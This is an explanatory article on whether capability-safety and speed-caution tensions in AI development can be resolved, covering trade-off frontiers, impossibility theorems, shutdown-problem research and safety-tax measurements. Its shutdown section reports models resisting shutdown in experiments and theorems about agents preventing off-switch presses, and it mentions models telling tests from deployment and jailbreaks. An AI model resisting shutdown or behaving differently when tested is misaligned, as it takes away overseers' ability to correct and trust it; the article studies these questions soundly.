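# Capability against safety, speed against caution: whether the tensions in developing AI can be resolved

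## What the tensions are and what resolving them would mean

Developers of advanced AI want systems that can do more without doing serious harm, and these two aims often conflict. Capability is what an AI system can do, and researchers usually measure it by the difficulty or length of the tasks it completes. Safety is the degree to which a system avoids serious harm, whether through its own conduct, accident or misuse. Alignment is the part of safety that concerns whether a system pursues what its developers and users intend. A system can do what its user intends and still be unsafe, for instance when the user wants to break into a hospital's network.

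The conflict matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, points out that the skill that lets such a model write working software also lets it write malware. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening. Their accounts show that insiders are worried and don't measure the gap, but insiders work with the models before anyone else does.

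### How developers build a frontier model

Developers start by collecting text, images and other material from across the internet, cleaning it and removing duplicates. They can begin safety work at this stage by removing material that teaches dangerous skills, such as some virology papers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples can be ten times as effective at stopping people from later retraining a model for harm as defences added after training. Removing them may also leave the model without some useful knowledge.

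Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers make most of the safety decisions at this stage before the run: what data to use, how well to protect the model from theft, and whether to start at all. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved its next run from November 2026 to January for such reasons.

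Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks or for answers people prefer. Rewards for results suit mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer, and they mostly raise capability. Rewards for preferred answers are the main way to make a model helpful and harmless. People rate the model's answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kind they rate highly. Human approval is an imperfect measure of good conduct, and models trained this way sometimes flatter their users. Developers also train models to withstand "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get around a model's refusals.

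Developers alternate this training with testing. They check whether the model has dangerous capabilities, and they have testers play the part of attackers. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what happens in use, and since early 2025 models have more often distinguished tests from real deployment.

Before release, developers build the model into a product. They add filters for harmful requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's written reasoning. These monitors depend on monitorability, which is how well people or other programs can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. Developers can also open the product to a few users first and watch what happens. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, gives up most of these controls, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

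### Two tensions

The tension between capability and safety is a property of the system, so it can arise even for a developer with no rivals and unlimited time. It exists when, among the designs a developer can build, the ones that do more useful work also fail more dangerously, or when each safeguard takes away some useful work. Sandboxing, for example, limits what an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools with little supervision) can access. Blocking an agent from posting to the internet prevents it from doing harm by posting, but also from doing any job that requires posting.

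Speed and caution are properties of the development process. Suppose a developer holds a finished model for six weeks of further tests, and it passes them all. The model is as capable and as safe as it was before, so the developer hasn't traded one for the other. But a less cautious competitor may have taken some of the developer's customers in the meantime. Six weeks is a substantial delay when leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay that Mathur describes.

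When does speed become a safety problem? *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a simple condition. Let $\tau_{\text{AI}}$ be the typical interval between important capability changes reaching deployment, and $\tau_{\text{response}}$ the time people need to assess a change and respond adequately. The two are out of step when

$$\tau_{\text{AI}} < \tau_{\text{response}}.$$

If a change ships every two months and a proper response takes three, a team that handles changes one at a time gets through only four of the six that ship each year. The same paper notes that existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and that the developer can hold a change back until controls are ready, so this gap is a warning sign but doesn't prove there is danger.

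Capability and safety can also be measured separately. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models apply abstract human rights to people's actual lives, scored 15 models on both. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on harm, where a higher score means safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on harm. On this test, safety hardly changed as capability rose. This is one benchmark with its own idea of harm, and we can probably learn little from it about weapons or runaway agents.

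Several related pairs come up in the same debates:

- Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when an answer that serves an honest user would serve a malicious one equally well.
- Openness and security conflict because published weights let outside researchers study and adapt a model and let anyone strip out its safeguards.
- Competition and coordination conflict if each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, a picture that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out in order to dispute it.
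- Dispersed control of AI puts powerful systems in more hands that might misuse them, while concentrated control leaves everyone dependent on a few owners and on the faults in their models.

### The trade-off frontier

Whether a gain in safety means giving up some capability depends on which design a developer starts from. Here are five designs for the same product, with made-up numbers.

| Design | Useful work (tasks completed out of 100) | Serious failures (per 10,000 tasks) | On the frontier? |
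|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 65 | 4 | Yes |
| C | 85 | 12 | Yes |
| D | 55 | 9 | No: B does more and fails less |
| E | 80 | 20 | No: C does more and fails less |

The trade-off frontier is the set of designs on which a developer can improve one aim only by giving up some of the other. Here those designs are A, B and C. Designs D and E are bad choices because they are off the frontier. A company that sells E faces no dilemma yet, because switching to C would give it five more completed tasks per hundred and eight fewer failures per ten thousand. It has to trade one aim against the other only once it has reached C. When a company defends a dangerous product by saying that safety would have meant giving up too much, a good first question is whether the product was on the frontier.

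A safety tax, which many researchers call the alignment tax, is whatever a developer gives up in performance, money or time to make a system safe. In the table, a developer that will accept at most four failures has to use B instead of C, and gives up 20 tasks in every hundred. The tax varies a good deal in real systems, depending on the model and the task. Stronger alignment in the experiments in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) lowered a small Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems from 82.2 to 65.5, while a Llama model of similar size lost only about two points. Both models' scores on a test of truthfulness went up.

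*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports what looks like a real tradeoff between safety and helpfulness. Across all the training methods tested, the results fell roughly along a line: safer agents were generally less helpful, and one measure accounted for 77% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once produced another point on the same line. But some models that supplied training data for the experiments scored high on both, often by gathering information first and then offering the user clear options instead of acting. The line therefore seems to describe those training methods, and better designs were possible.

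### Four meanings of "resolved"

A claim that someone has resolved one of these conflicts can mean four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The conflict may have been only apparent. Design E is one example. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler one, a game between a defender and an attacker. An AI knows which of four equally likely situations the players are in, and anything it reveals goes to both of them. In two of the situations the knowledge lets the defender win, and in the other two it lets the attacker win. If the AI stays silent, the defender's expected payoff is 1/2. If it reveals everything, the gains cancel and the payoff is still 1/2. But if it reveals the situation only in the two cases that favour the defender, and leaves both players guessing in the others, the defender's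 expected payoff rises to 3/4, so in this game the AI can help the defender without also helping the attacker.

Or research may move the frontier until safety requires giving up almost no capability. Suppose someone invents a design F that completes 85 tasks with three failures. B and C drop off the frontier, and the limit of four failures no longer reduces the number of tasks completed. A stays on the frontier because it still fails least. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) is a modest real example. Its new training method gave several Qwen and Gemma models a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than the methods it was compared with, at least according to the AI judges that did the scoring. A trade-off remained, though, and a better trade-off counts as a resolution in this sense only when the remaining loss is too small to affect anyone's choice.

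A cheap safeguard does no good if developers gain by skipping it, so some people think the tension would be resolved once rules and incentives ensure that nobody gains by neglecting safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a reason to treat this problem separately from technical progress. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (a race), while safety research advances at its own speed. For some levels of danger, racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone, even when safety research moves almost as fast as development can. The model is much simpler than the actual industry, but the result counts against the hope that better safety research would end the race by itself.

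Finally, the conflict may remain, and someone chooses a balance they can defend. Amodei took roughly this position when, as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but still argued for slowing down. Whoever picks design B over design A should be able to say why four failures are acceptable and who will suffer them; choosing a point in the middle isn't enough. With AI, the people who suffer the failures often neither built nor bought the system, so a balance that suits the developer and its customers may still be a bad one.

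### Inherent and contingent conflicts

Which of these resolutions is possible depends on whether the conflict is inherent, meaning it would arise for any possible system or developer, or contingent, meaning it arises from present methods or institutions. A better method or a new law may resolve a contingent conflict, but no amount of research can remove an inherent one.

Claims that a conflict is inherent usually rest on an assumption, and it pays to find it. Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they asked what a hostile coworker might try on them, it supplied a list, which a hostile coworker could of course use too. They then proved a general version for a large class of games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Three things cannot all hold:

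1. The AI always tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy.
2. In at least one game, the attacker does not learn enough to work out his.
3. The AI gives both of them the same advice, because it cannot tell them apart.

The reason is that anyone who has the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, although finding either from scratch is hard. The theorem also assumes that the attacker computes at least as well as the defender, so a cleverer AI would not help.

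The third condition need not hold, however. Companies can vet their users, and already do when they release a new frontier model to approved organisations first. Vetting is imperfect, because an attacker can pose as a defender as long as the advice is worth the effort. Even so, it changes the practical question from whether companies can escape the conflict to how well they can know their users.

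The tension over the sandbox is partly permanent and partly contingent. No agent will ever be able to edit a file it cannot reach. But developers need to confine agents because they cannot yet give firm assurances about what an agent will do, and that could change. Even contingent tensions can be hard to resolve. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years, so a conflict that a law could end may well outlast several generations of models.

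Someone who has to handle such a conflict first needs to test whether it is inherent. The next steps are to measure what is given up for safety, find ways to give up less, and choose what to build first and how fast to go. After that, they need to understand why competitors cut corners on safety, and how promises, common rules and agreements between states might hold those competitors to higher standards. These remedies carry dangers of their own, which need checking before anyone calls the conflict resolved.

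## Arguments that capability must come at the cost of safety

Some people argue that no improvement in methods would remove the conflict between capability and safety. Their arguments range from a short forum post to theorems modelled on Kurt Gödel's work in logic. Such an argument might show that no system can be both safe and capable, but more often it shows only that no method guarantees both in every conceivable case. Computer scientists have worked within limits of this weaker kind since the 1930s, when Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every other program, whether that program will ever stop.

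### The constraint argument

*There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the simplest version of the argument. It claims that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. Wanting more of the goal then pushes developers towards the unsafe agent. The post calls this "probably true under fairly weak assumptions" but doesn't define "goal", "agent" or "safely", so there is no proof to check.

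A weaker claim is easy to prove. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be all the designs a developer could build, $\mathcal{S}$ the safe ones among them, and $U(d)$ the useful work that design $d$ does. Then

$$\max_{d \in \mathcal{S}} U(d) \;\le\; \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} U(d).$$

The most capable safe design is one of the available designs, so the most capable design overall does at least as much work. The same argument applies to any restricted choice, such as choosing a chess move or a holiday. It uses no facts about AI, so we probably can't learn much about AI from it.

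A safety limit reduces capability only if it rules out all of the most capable designs. Among the five made-up designs in the previous section's table, a limit of 12 serious failures per 10,000 tasks still allows design C. No other design completes more than C's 85 tasks per hundred, so nothing is lost. A limit of nine failures rules out C and leaves B as the best choice, a loss of 20 tasks per hundred. Tightening the limit from nine to four loses nothing more, because B has only four failures. A limit of one leaves only A, and the loss grows to 45 tasks per hundred.

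The post's argument requires safety limits to cause a strict loss of capability for almost every goal, and the inequality doesn't show that they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that tasks very often don't need state-of-the-art intelligence. Its example is a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver but poses a negligible risk of escaping control, because it can do little besides drive. Limiting the car to driving takes away nothing its passengers want. A loss is more likely with a general agent that manages a company's computers, because a sandbox would also block useful work. One commenter on the post suspected that every agent is essentially safe below some level of ability, probably not far above an average human's, and that more and more agents are unsafe above it. If that's right, safety limits will take away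 very little capability until agents pass that level, and quite a lot as they move further beyond it.

The argument also assumes a strange buyer. Hardly anyone wants as many completed tasks as possible whatever else happens. People want the work done without disasters, so harm belongs in the goal itself. Suppose each completed task is worth \$1 to the buyer and each serious failure costs $L$ dollars. Over 10,000 tasks the three designs on the frontier are worth:

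- A: $4{,}000 - L$
- B: $6{,}500 - 4L$
- C: $8{,}500 - 12L$

C is the best buy when a failure costs less than \$250, B when it costs between \$250 and about \$833, and A when it costs more. At \$1,000 per failure, A is worth \$3,000 and C loses the buyer \$3,500. C is the worse product at that failure cost, so a buyer who picks A isn't sacrificing anything for safety.

This reply seems right about buyers, but it depends on who pays for the damage. If a failure does \$1,000 of damage and the buyer bears only \$200 of it, the buyer will choose C and strangers will bear the rest. The reply also depends on someone measuring the harm, because a design that does a lot of harm of a kind nobody counted can still rank first.

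### A checker that cannot check one program

A theorem has an advantage over a forum post, because it has to define its terms. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. An earlier version spoke of safety and general intelligence instead of accuracy and human-level reasoning, which sounds more alarming. The definitions are:

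- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain by answering "don't know".
- A group of people trust the system if they assume it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving every instance of a task that a person can provably solve.

The proof adapts Gödel's and Turing's arguments. It uses a system, $A$, whose task is to say whether programs eventually stop, and a program, $G$, that runs $A$ on $G$'s own code. If $A$ answers "stops", $G$ loops forever. If $A$ answers anything else, $G$ stops at once.

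If $A$ answered "stops", $G$ would loop forever and the answer would be wrong, which an accurate system never allows. So $A$ gives some other answer, and $G$ stops. Anyone who trusts $A$ can follow these steps and conclude that $G$ stops, while $A$ has to answer "don't know". A person can therefore provably solve an instance that $A$ cannot, so $A$ lacks human-level reasoning as defined. This simple version assumes that $A$ always gives an answer, but the full proof does not. Retraining $A$ to handle $G$ doesn't help, because someone can write a new $G$ for the new system.

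Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, finding routes through a network, and checking whether a program ever enters a state marked as harmful. They also relax the requirement of perfect accuracy. A system that always responds, and whose stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the truth, will still abstain on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99.

None of this rules out a safe system. The accurate system safely abstains on $G$, and so fails to solve a puzzle that somebody built to defeat it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. Their conclusion depends largely on their definition of human-level reasoning, under which a system that fails on one provable instance fails altogether. People would struggle to meet that standard too, since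 nobody can correctly answer yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be no?" The theorem also doesn't distinguish people from machines, because a second AI system that assumed $A$ was accurate could work out, as a person can, that $G$ stops.

### Agents and their off-switches

Unlike a system that abstains, an agent that resists being shut down may cause harm. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the challenge of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Its three theorems suggest that this is harder than it sounds. In the theorems, "prefers" describes only how an agent chooses and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

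In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it. If it leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability $g$. Trying to prevent the press lowers this to $f$, and trying to cause it raises it to $h$. Under conditions that look harmless, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably choose to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will choose to cause it. Suppose an agent maximises expected value and values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, with $g = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$. Leaving the button alone is worth $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7$, and preventing the press is worth $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.4$. Thornley's result also covers many agents that don't maximise expected value.

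An agent with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed would leave the button alone. But the Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. An agent that can't rank most outcomes wouldn't interfere with the button, but it would also be bad at choosing between plans.

According to the Third Theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. Suppose an agent will gain 10 units ten steps from now if it prevents a press, and it discounts gains by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. It will give up as much as $10\gamma^{10}$ units today, which is about 3.5 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 9 when $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent also needs patience to do weeks of groundwork for a distant result, so a developer who trains patience away loses useful work. Of the three theorems, this one comes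 closest to showing a real conflict between capability and safety.

Even so, the theorems apply only to agents that meet all their conditions. To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, designers must make it violate at least one condition, so Thornley uses the conditions as a guide to solutions. On a first look, he found no condition that was clearly both feasible to violate and likely to help.

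In later work, Thornley has proposed incomplete preferences. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will take the tea if it comes with a free biscuit, but someone torn between two careers usually won't choose one just because it pays a dollar more. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap, and he wants agents to have such gaps between futures of different lengths. Such an agent would prefer five coins in an hour to three in an hour, but would have no preference between three coins in an hour and a hundred in a day. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to run longer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also defends incomplete preferences, using a model in which a person's instructions to an AI assistant include whether to shut down.

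Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents in small grid games. The agents learned to choose each available game length about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as that length allowed. But the measure of usefulness compares an agent only with the best result for the length it chose. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100. An agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins and still gets full marks, while an ordinary agent would always play the long game and collect 100. Thorstad calls this loss a high safety tax. It would probably be lower in jobs where the user decides how long the agent runs.

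Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when he asks. An AI agent could respond to a shutdown request in a similar way, because the request is evidence that people may have noticed a danger, and because an agent that gives weight to human preferences won't treat defying a request the same as honouring it. Such an agent breaks one of Thornley's conditions, that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the shutdown button and not about the tampering itself. Thornley thinks an aversion to tampering would be hard to train. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives another reason for caution. In its model, the human and the AI each have private information, and giving either of them more information can make the AI defer either more or less.

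The experiments so far don't settle the argument. Schlatter and colleagues, whose results Thorstad reports, gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The results suggest that resistance depends a good deal on instructions and training. They are weak evidence of how a stronger agent with something to lose would behave, because the models tested were from 2025 and had nothing serious at stake.

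Krakovna and Kramár (2023) prove another theorem about shutdown, for an agent in a situation it never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Given a reward function that favours shutting down, one can swap the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. The new function fits the training equally well, but it favours staying on if the agent is patient enough. So the chance of shutting down is at most one half, and it falls as the number of such states grows. Thorstad objects that real systems generalise. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because no albino snake appeared in training. Without the assumption of equal likelihood, we can infer little from the theorem about what a trained model will do.

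Even an agent that always respects its off-switch would respect it in a thief's hands, so preventing misalignment can make misuse easier.

### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a preprint, makes the boldest claim, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. It starts by arguing that developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule of good conduct, yet they would need that full list to produce examples that mark each rule's boundaries. This assumes that learning requires a complete set of examples, which it doesn't. Children learn to add from a few hundred sums and can then add numbers they haven't been shown.

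Yao then makes four assumptions:

1. The system is flexible enough to fit any pattern on a given number of inputs.
2. A system counts as safe only if someone has proved that no possible input leads to catastrophe.
3. More error never means less risk.
4. Society tolerates less and less error as systems become more powerful.

He builds five "pillars of impossibility" on these. The one about computation is sound. Given a logical formula with $m$ yes-or-no inputs, one can build a system that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. Proving that the system is always safe then means proving that the formula is true for all $2^m$ combinations of inputs. Nobody knows a fast method that does this for every formula, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

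This result counts against a universal safety checker, but it doesn't show that any particular system is unsafe, or even hard to check. Suppose an agent controls a valve through a simple limiter that keeps the pressure from passing a fixed level. An inspector can check the limiter and ignore the agent, however clever it is. The result also applies only to very small tolerances. Thirty binary inputs have about a billion combinations, so one bad combination means an error rate of about one in a billion. If a developer can accept failures in 1% of cases, about 300 random tests without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that the system meets that limit, provided the tests resemble real use.

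Yao replies that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with one error in a billion, would still make an error every 11.6 days on average, and that capable systems may seek out the rare cases testers missed. Attackers certainly look for such cases. This is a good reason to want guarantees for powerful systems, but it doesn't show that every useful system is hard to check.

The geometric pillar is the claim that safe systems make up a set of measure zero, so a random choice of a network's parameters would almost never land on one. The proof defines a safety margin that changes smoothly with the parameters, and counts a network as safe if the margin is at least $\epsilon$. It fails because it relies on the false claim that an arbitrarily small change can always push the margin below $\epsilon$. If the margin is 0.3 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, every small enough change leaves the margin above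 0.1, so the network lies inside a region of safe networks. In the preprint's own experiment, about 186 of 50,000 random simple policies (0.372%) fell below its hazard threshold, where a set of measure zero should have given none.

The other arguments mostly assume their conclusions. One calculation finds that safety is extremely rare by assuming that exactly one of all the possible yes-or-no functions on $m$ inputs is safe. That is one in 65,536 for $m = 4$, and a far smaller share for larger $m$. By the same reasoning, a network could never learn any particular skill, such as telling whether a number is even, because that is also one function among all of them. The argument about rare disasters assumes that a system can learn about a one-in-a-million event only from about a million independent real cases, which leaves out simulations and general rules. Another argument, that improving capability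 generally makes safety worse, is based on a description of what capability and safety are like instead of a proof. Measurements on language models are much more mixed.

The preprint shows that a safety guarantee covering every possible system and every input is unachievable in practice. This result is considerably weaker than the one stated in its abstract, and it doesn't rule out systems that are both safe and capable.

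### Image classifiers: a conflict that theory did not require

Researchers have already had a similar argument about image classifiers, and they had data to test it on. A change too slight for a person to notice can often make a classifier mistake a panda for something else. Developers can train classifiers to withstand such attacks, but the hardened classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. The argument was about whether that loss is inevitable.

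*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that a classifier's robustness to attack can conflict with its accuracy. In the paper's example, a classifier guesses a label, either $+1$ or $-1$, from one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak clue is a random number that leans slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak clues that lean by 0.03 each, any single one is right about 51% of the time, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak clue by 0.06 away from the label reverses the lean, and the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift is too small to flip the strong clue.

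A classifier that relies on the strong clue gets 95% with or without an attack. To beat 95% it has to trust the weak clues in the one case in 20 where the strong clue is wrong. The attacker can make an ordinary case look exactly like one of those exceptions, and ordinary cases are 19 times as common. That is where the theorem's number comes from: if a classifier errs on a fraction $\delta$ of normal cases, its accuracy under attack is at most

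$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta.$$

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore gets at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% gets at most 76%. More data or a better training method wouldn't help, because the conflict lies in the task itself.

To test whether real images are like this, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured four standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and a subset of ImageNet (larger photographs). They looked for the closest pairs of images with different labels, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

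| Images | Usual attack size | Twice the attack size | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In every image collection tested, images from different classes were more than twice the attack size apart, once a handful of duplicate and very noisy images were set aside. That gap is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If different classes are at least $2r$ apart, where $r$ is the attack size, a classifier can give each image the label of the nearest class. An attacker who moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the label stays the same.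 The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed has no such gap, because its clues are noisy enough for the two classes to overlap.

This proof assumes access to the complete set of possible cat pictures. Nobody has that set, so nobody can build the ideal classifier the proof describes. In practice, Yang and colleagues still found a large trade-off on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave 93.81% accuracy on normal images and 0% under attack, while the most robust of the standard methods they compared gave 84.46% and 48.58%. Some of the loss came from poor training. On SVHN, they added dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, to one robust method. Accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% on normal images and from 54.37% to 62.41% under attack. On MNIST, the easiest collection, their larger network became robust without losing accuracy on normal images.

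Later work explains why the trade-off might persist even though a better classifier exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A learner can easily reach perfect ordinary accuracy on any of them, but every learning method averages less than 51% accuracy under attack across the family, because the training examples don't show which robust classifier is the right one. That average weights all the tasks equally, so a learner with prior knowledge of the task could do better. People seem to have such knowledge, since human vision is both accurate and hard to fool with small changes. Tsipras and colleagues point out, however, that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks.

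Robustness and accuracy were still in conflict in practice at the end of 2024. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), an overview of the field, described a trade-off between them as typical. So the conflict lasted for years even though it was not inevitable.

### Questions to ask of an impossibility claim

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that only narrow AI "can be certified safe forever".

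In this argument, a general system is one that can run any program and modify itself. Certification means that an algorithm establishes that the system is safe, and that this result continues to hold as the system changes. A developer who accepts strong evidence that one version of a model is safe in one kind of use requires much less.

**Does the result concern the worst case or the typical case?** Results of this kind rule out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every system. An algorithm can still be right about many systems and answer "don't know" about the others. It matters more to a developer whether the algorithm can handle the system they want to build. But an attacker who can choose the case may choose the worst one.

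This result depends on the assumption that the system changes itself without being checked again, since the paper accepts that an algorithm can check a general system at one fixed moment. A developer could therefore freeze each version and check it before allowing another change. This would slow development somewhat, and slow it more as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

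## Measuring what safety costs a model

Developers have to measure how much capability they give up by making a particular model safer, because they can't derive it from a theorem. The calculation is only a subtraction, but the answer depends heavily on the tests, the starting point and the safety method.

### Before and after

A fair measurement has five steps:

1. Keep a copy of the model from just before the safety measure.
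2. Choose general tests, such as mathematics and programming, and safety tests, such as a set of harmful requests, before seeing any results.
3. Apply the safety measure and change nothing else.
4. Run both versions on all the tests with the same settings.
5. Subtract, and report the changes in capability and in safety side by side.

If $C$ is the average score on the general tests, the safety tax is

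$$T = C_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{after}}.$$

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax this way, so a positive $T$ is a loss and a negative one is a gain. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, but counts any gain as zero. This can overstate the average tax when results are noisy. Suppose a safety measure has no effect, but luck raises the score by a point in one experiment and lowers it by a point in the next. The average tax is zero if the gain counts, and half a point if it doesn't.

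Luck matters a good deal on small tests. Researchers often use a year's problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. There are only 30 of them, so each is worth 3.3 points. If both versions of a model answer $n$ questions and get a share $p$ of them right, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When both versions of a model get about half the questions right, it takes about 20,000 questions for a one-point loss to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance. Several thousand may be enough if both versions answer the same questions and mostly agree. Few researchers seem to check whether such differences could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how people evaluate language models, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty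 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The formula also leaves out:

- extra computing, both in training and whenever a monitor checks an answer
- harmless requests that the safer model refuses by mistake
- the people who write training examples and judge answers
- the delay while all this goes on.

### The first measurements on chat models

Anthropic's researchers started with modest steps to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that these steps did not reduce the performance of large models.

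Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, went further and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on human preferences. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to users' requests and ranked the model's own attempts, and a second model learned to predict the rankings so that it could supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. GPT-3's scores on several standard language tests fell. The team then mixed in some of the original pretraining, so that the model went on learning to predict ordinary text while it learned from the rewards. These are the scores of the largest model, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

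| Test | Before | After preference training | With pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining data recovered about three-quarters of the lost performance on DROP and on translation, and all of it on the other two benchmarks. But the DROP result depended on whether the prompt included worked examples. Without them, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing raised it only to 15.2.

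The final training run added less than 2% to the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, even though mixing in the old data had doubled the run's length. It used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a million billion operations a second for a day.

In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the final model's answers to GPT-3's, but the model had been trained mostly to be helpful. It usually followed harmful instructions too, and when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it offered tips. The losses in the table are therefore weak evidence of how much performance a model loses when it is trained to refuse.

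In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models of several sizes to be helpful and harmless. The small models lost general ability. The two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), improved on tests without worked examples and did about as well as before on tests with them. Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and still scored lower on HellaSwag, a test both teams used, until Ouyang and colleagues mixed in its original training data. Bai and colleagues also point out that they collected their training data using 52-billion-parameter models, which may have favoured the larger models.

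### Helpfulness against harmlessness

A model can become less useful to talk to without losing any general ability. Bai and colleagues collected two sets of data. In one, people asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, people tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer, so that training could steer away from it. The researchers trained one model to score the more helpful answers higher and another to score the less harmful answers higher. Each did much worse than chance on the other's data. When a request was harmful, the helpfulness model usually gave the higher score to the more harmful reply.

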